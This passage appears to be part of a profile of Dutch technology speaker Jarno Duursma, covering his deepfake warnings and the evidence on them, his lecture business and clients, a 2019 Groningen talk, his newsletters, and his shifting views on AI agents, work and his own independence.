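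The technological remedies have a mixed record. Detectors exist, but they have not become a safeguard that runs in the background like a spam filter. Controlled capture has made more progress. In 2021 Truepic, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA, which develops a standard for attaching digitally signed information about a file's origin. The standard doesn't need a blockchain.

The evidence so far is against a general collapse of trust. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested a more ordinary form of Duursma's Helsinki scenario. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely dismissed a story as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This worked against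 written reports but largely failed against video, the kind of evidence Duursma worried about most, and it didn't lower people's general trust in the media. Video may become easier to dismiss if people stop thinking it is hard to fake.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, that fears about generative AI's effect on the 2024 elections had been exaggerated, partly because it is hard to change many people's votes with any kind of message. This is a reason to doubt that Duursma's election scenario is a general danger, though a single well-timed fake could still matter in a close race.

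His prediction of apathy is the hardest to judge. It assumes that people know they can't tell real from fake and therefore stop caring. If De Vreese is right, many people don't know this yet and are still more likely to trust a fake picture than to doubt a real one. Duursma also never says how far trust would have to fall, or by when, to count as an infocalypse.

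## Lectures, newsletters and press work

Duursma gives away his 2019 reports and his newsletter *Trending in Tech*, so lectures are probably his main source of income. He told the trade site Recruitment Tech in 2023 that he had never expected to make a living from his interest in technology. His last employer was the UWV, the Dutch unemployment benefits agency, for which he began writing about finding a job through social media. He was invited to speak after his first book sold well.

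### How the bookings work

Organisers can phone Duursma directly or fill in a form on his website, to which his assistant replies with a quotation. He promises a preliminary conversation of at least an hour and a talk adapted to the audience. In an interview on his *Speaker AI* page, he told Marijne, a ten-year-old pupil, how he prepares. The client tells him who will be there, why the event is taking place and what they would like to hear. He then picks two or three messages or feelings to convey, and reads or watches videos about them.

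Once a client accepts his price quote, Duursma sends photographs, a technical briefing and a biography. The biography is probably why organisers such as Noorderlink introduce him in nearly his own words.

Clients can also book him through agencies, including A-Speakers, Speakers Academy and GSpeakers, which sell talks on set subjects. An older list, GSpeakers' *Jarno Duursma keynote speaker*, includes deepfakes, synthetic media, "Tech Trends 2030" and non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the blockchain certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021. Speakers Academy now lists six subjects, all about AI, including agents, practical tools, ethics and the future of work. Duursma says every presentation is unique, but he also told Marijne that a speaker needs a subject he can talk about hundreds or even thousands of times. He therefore probably tailors mostly the examples and the emphasis.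 Ben Vester of COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, wrote that Duursma had connected his talk to the organisation's strategy.

Duursma says his clients include Nestlé, DHL, BMW and the banks ING, Rabobank and ABN Amro. He also lists public bodies, including the municipalities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam, the police, the public prosecution service, the Groningen university hospital UMCG and his former employer, the UWV. He gives only names and logos, without dates or subjects, so it is unclear whether he gave a client one short talk or worked with it for years.

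Duursma says he has given more than 1,500 presentations, with an average rating of 9.1 out of 10. A-Speakers repeats both figures and Noorderlink the first, but there is no sign that either made its own count. According to the trade federation FHI, his speaking career began in 2011. That would make about a hundred talks a year, which is feasible for a professional speaker. The rating is harder to interpret because Duursma doesn't say who gave the marks or how many of the talks they cover.

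### An afternoon in Groningen

The fullest account of a Duursma lecture written by someone else is Groningen Digital Business Centre's *GDBC-event over AI en menselijk ongemak* (2019). The centre, part of the University of Groningen, had invited him to speak on AI and human unease on 29 October 2019. The centre was his host, so its report is friendly. Bas Baalmans of the centre later recommended one of Duursma's webinars, and Duursma uses the recommendation on his website.

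Duursma began with the two questions he said people ask most, whether robots will take our jobs and whether AI will become conscious. According to the centre, he answered both with a wholehearted no. His answer on jobs was simpler than the one in his 2017 book, which had allowed for a difficult transition.

He then asked why AI still makes people uneasy. One reason he gave was the uncanny valley, the unpleasant feeling people get from robots that look almost human. Another was emotion detection software, which can infer from a voice how someone feels and may also pick up signs of Parkinson's disease. Companies' interest in such data worried him.

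In the second half of his argument, Duursma said that people need unease. He feared that they were losing the ability to bear it because everything now comes on demand and made to measure. Digital services often appear where people find contact with others awkward, and those who always take the easier route may lose social skills and rely less on their own creativity. He advised people to seek out discomfort and train what he called the "ongemaksspier" (discomfort muscle), while paying attention to their own awareness.

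The lecture combined two worries that call for different responses. Practising difficult phone calls may make someone better at dealing with people, but it does not stop a company from analysing the recording. That problem needs rules on what companies may collect, a subject Duursma had covered in his book. The advice also assumes that awkward contact is good for people, which is plausible for a shy student but less so for a patient who would rather not discuss an embarrassing complaint face to face.

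After the break Duursma joined a panel with the digital consultant Frido van Driem, the technology entrepreneur Domenique van der Niet and Jenny van Doorn, a professor who studies how people respond to robots. Van Doorn's research had found that consumers and patients, including older people, still felt uncomfortable when robots took over social tasks. This discomfort may slow the replacement of human contact that Duursma fears, but it gives less protection against apps and websites, which can remove a conversation without resembling a person.

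The audience of alumni, entrepreneurs, researchers, staff and students supplied propositions for the panel to debate. One discussion was about whether a self-driving car's software should protect the occupants or other road users in a dangerous situation. The panel and audience agreed that such a question is hard to put into numbers. The centre wrote that Duursma's conclusion drew many interesting questions, but it did not record any of them or any objections to what he had said.

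### Staying human, and what to automate

Duursma spoke on the same theme at TEDxApeldoorn, a local event licensed by the conference organisation TED, in a talk called "Hoe menselijk te blijven in het tijdperk van kunstmatige intelligentie" (How to stay human in the age of artificial intelligence). Speakers Academy lists the recording without a date. His website includes an English version of the title among his popular lectures. He also addressed the question in a 2023 presentation about what remains for people when AI does their tasks better.

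He gave a more practical answer when Computable interviewed him at TBX, a trade fair in Utrecht. The fair took place on 2 and 3 November. The year was almost certainly 2022, because Computable discussed software that turns text into pictures and video but didn't mention ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that month, and because Duursma was due to close a recruitment conference on 2 November 2023.

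At TBX, Duursma advised using AI to supplement one's own creativity. Software had helped him think up half the slides in his presentation. He would enter an idea, and it returned images, clips and scenarios for a company's future that had not occurred to him. He warned that people might accept finished products and stop using their own imagination, and said he would rather cycle through a forest than watch a film of one.

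A year later he said in Recruitment Tech that he never wrote with ChatGPT, because writing showed him his blind spots and made him argue with himself. But he dictated notes to AudioPen, an app that turns speech into a nearly coherent text, and used the result as an outline. He thought recruiters could safely let AI write job advertisements or schedule ten interviews, but he found the many automated personal messages he received on LinkedIn extremely lazy. He said that senders who hoped to build a relationship with him achieved the opposite.

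Duursma wanted recruiters to be free to keep work they enjoy or find meaningful, such as the first conversation with a candidate, even if software could do it. But in the same interview he predicted that mediocre recruiters would drop out and that those who ignored the software would soon become irrelevant. These positions are hard to combine, because a self-employed writer can decide to write slowly, but a recruiter's employer may compare the cost of an hour's conversation with that of a chatbot. Duursma's "inner compass" helps people decide which work they want to keep, but he said little in the interview about the managers, contracts and competitors that determine whether they can.

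### Newsletters, podcast and press

Duursma publishes two newsletters, *Trending in Tech* and *Signals from the Future*. On his contact page he puts their combined subscribers at more than 47,000. On his blog he claims more than 29,000 for "his AI newsletter", which is probably *Trending in Tech*. The description of *Trending in Tech* in the newsletter directory Reletter gives 26,000 readers, most likely an earlier count of the same list. If the two larger figures date from about the same time, *Signals from the Future* has some 18,000 subscribers. People who subscribe to both newsletters may be counted twice, so the number of individual subscribers could be well below 47,000.

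*Trending in Tech* is a free Dutch newsletter on Substack about how AI affects people, work, organisations and society. Reletter counts 223 issues and classes it as weekly, although the four latest issues it lists span about three months.

Duursma has a podcast, *Listening to the Future*, which organisers and agencies describe as a technology podcast when they introduce him. He was also a guest on The Automagic Podcast, from the company BrainCreators. In a forty-minute episode titled *How to inspire, write and speak about AI*, he talked to Jasper Wognum about his work and gave advice on starting a book and preparing a presentation.

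Duursma's press work is the least documented part of his public role. He says he has written opinion articles for the newspapers FD, NRC and de Volkskrant, and Computable wrote that he contributes regularly to the last two, but neither gives titles or dates. His website also lists broadcasters and programmes, including NOS, RTL 4, EenVandaag and the business radio station BNR, without dates. iO Digital repeated several of these names when it announced his talk. The claims may well be true, but a name on such a list could refer to a studio interview or to one quoted sentence, and the list doesn't show what he argued.

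Duursma often starts from a new product or technique and asks what it could do to people who have never thought about it. In a blog post from about mid-2020, he discussed a new Apple Watch function that detects handwashing. He called it handy and saw great potential for building healthy habits, but he asked what Apple would learn and whether the watch would become a pushy health coach. Another article asks whether insurers may use Google Street View images to predict accidents and adjust premiums. In a third, he describes deepfakes as ideal cement for a rickety conspiracy theory.

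### Agents, work and OpenAI

Duursma's tone has become more urgent since 2019. In a magazine column that year, he warned of an infocalypse but called himself particularly optimistic about the future. He expected some people to feel something like friendship for computer systems, which has since happened with companion chatbots. He also worried that technology for seeing, hearing and thinking better would widen the gap between people with and without access to it. In 2022, Computable still described him as unworried about the future.

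By 2025 his talks had titles such as "De geruisloze overname door AI" (The silent takeover by AI). Recent issues of *Trending in Tech* listed on Reletter include "De waarheidsparadox van ChatGPT" (ChatGPT's truth paradox), "Bemoei je ermee!" (roughly "Get involved!") and one that calls an unnamed product or decision OpenAI's most reckless experiment so far. Writers choose headlines to attract readers, so they are weak evidence of what he argues, but they suggest that he now criticises a leading AI company by name and wants his readers to take part in the debate.

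In an opinion piece published by FHI ahead of the technology trade fair WoTS 2026, Duursma writes that people mainly underestimate the speed of AI. He says that AI systems write computer code extremely well, and that the digital world is made of code. He also says that agents can work together and solve increasingly complex problems on their own, and that autonomous systems are taking over much of today's knowledge work.

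This differs sharply from the wholehearted no of 2019, although the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can hand tasks to software and keep its staff. Still, the answer in Groningen would have reassured listeners, whereas the 2026 piece gives readers reason to wonder what their jobs will consist of. In 2023 Duursma had described a milder change, saying AI would support recruiters without fundamentally altering their work.

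Duursma advises companies to study what AI can do now, free some employees to work with it and give them room to experiment. He also wants companies to identify possible harms early, including a heavier workload, a loss of meaning in work and a decline in expertise. The concern about expertise adds a caution to his earlier optimism about beginners. People usually gain expertise by doing routine work first, so if agents do that work, a company may eventually have nobody able to check them.

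A-Speakers sells two lectures that develop these ideas. In one, Duursma argues that the combination of AI that writes convincing code, large investments and near-zero costs for each extra copy threatens companies that sell software subscriptions. The description calls this the "SaaS apocalypse" (SaaS stands for software as a service), although the lecture is advertised as a wake-up call without doomsday rhetoric. The other covers agents that plan, check and carry out work for longer periods, and AI that helps to improve AI by generating and testing variants of code.

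It also introduces "disposable software", programs that a team builds for one problem and throws away when something better exists. This makes sense for a small tool, such as one that sorts event registrations. It is less convincing for payroll or patient records, where someone also has to move the data safely, test the new program and answer for its mistakes every time the software is replaced.

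FHI announced Duursma as keynote speaker at the fair on 24 September 2026, with a programme for laboratories and equipment makers. The programme covered predictive maintenance, which uses data from a machine to estimate when it will need repair, the changing role of professionals, and the ethical risks. The opinion piece ended with an invitation to register for the fair, so it was also advertising.

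### Independence

Duursma describes himself as fully independent, with no "verborgen verdienmodel" (hidden revenue model), and A-Speakers calls him an independent technology critic. The claim is credible in a narrow sense, because he openly sells lectures and nothing in his published work suggests that he also sells AI software or takes a commission on it. He probably doesn't depend on any one client, since he has so many, and he regularly writes about risks that technology companies would rather not discuss.

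But he does have a financial interest in how important people think AI is. Organisations hire AI speakers when they believe that something big is happening and that they may be falling behind. Duursma's main message in 2026, that they underestimate how fast AI is developing, strengthens that belief. The message may be correct, and AI has developed quickly since he began lecturing on it, but his income is a reason to look for evidence from people who would earn nothing from the message.

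The market also influences his choice of subjects. His lecture list used to include NFTs but no longer does, though he may have used those talks to warn people about them. A talk on why a company can safely ignore AI for a few years would be hard to sell, and neither A-Speakers nor Speakers Academy offers one.

Duursma told Marijne that a presentation should convey a feeling as well as information, and that a speaker can sketch scenarios people find inspiring or a little scary. Marjoleine Gadella of the Utrecht arts school HKU called his lecture on synthetic media both interesting and frightening.

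Some of his clients also have a stake in what he says. Hewlett Packard sells computer systems, and the consultancy PwC, whose publications he used for his 2017 book, advises companies on technology. NRC and BNR are both clients and media outlets he cites as evidence of his expertise. The police and the prosecution service are also clients, and he interviewed an employee of each for his 2019 report. None of this shows that a client influenced his opinions. The dates and subjects of these assignments would show whether he commented on an organisation that had recently paid him.
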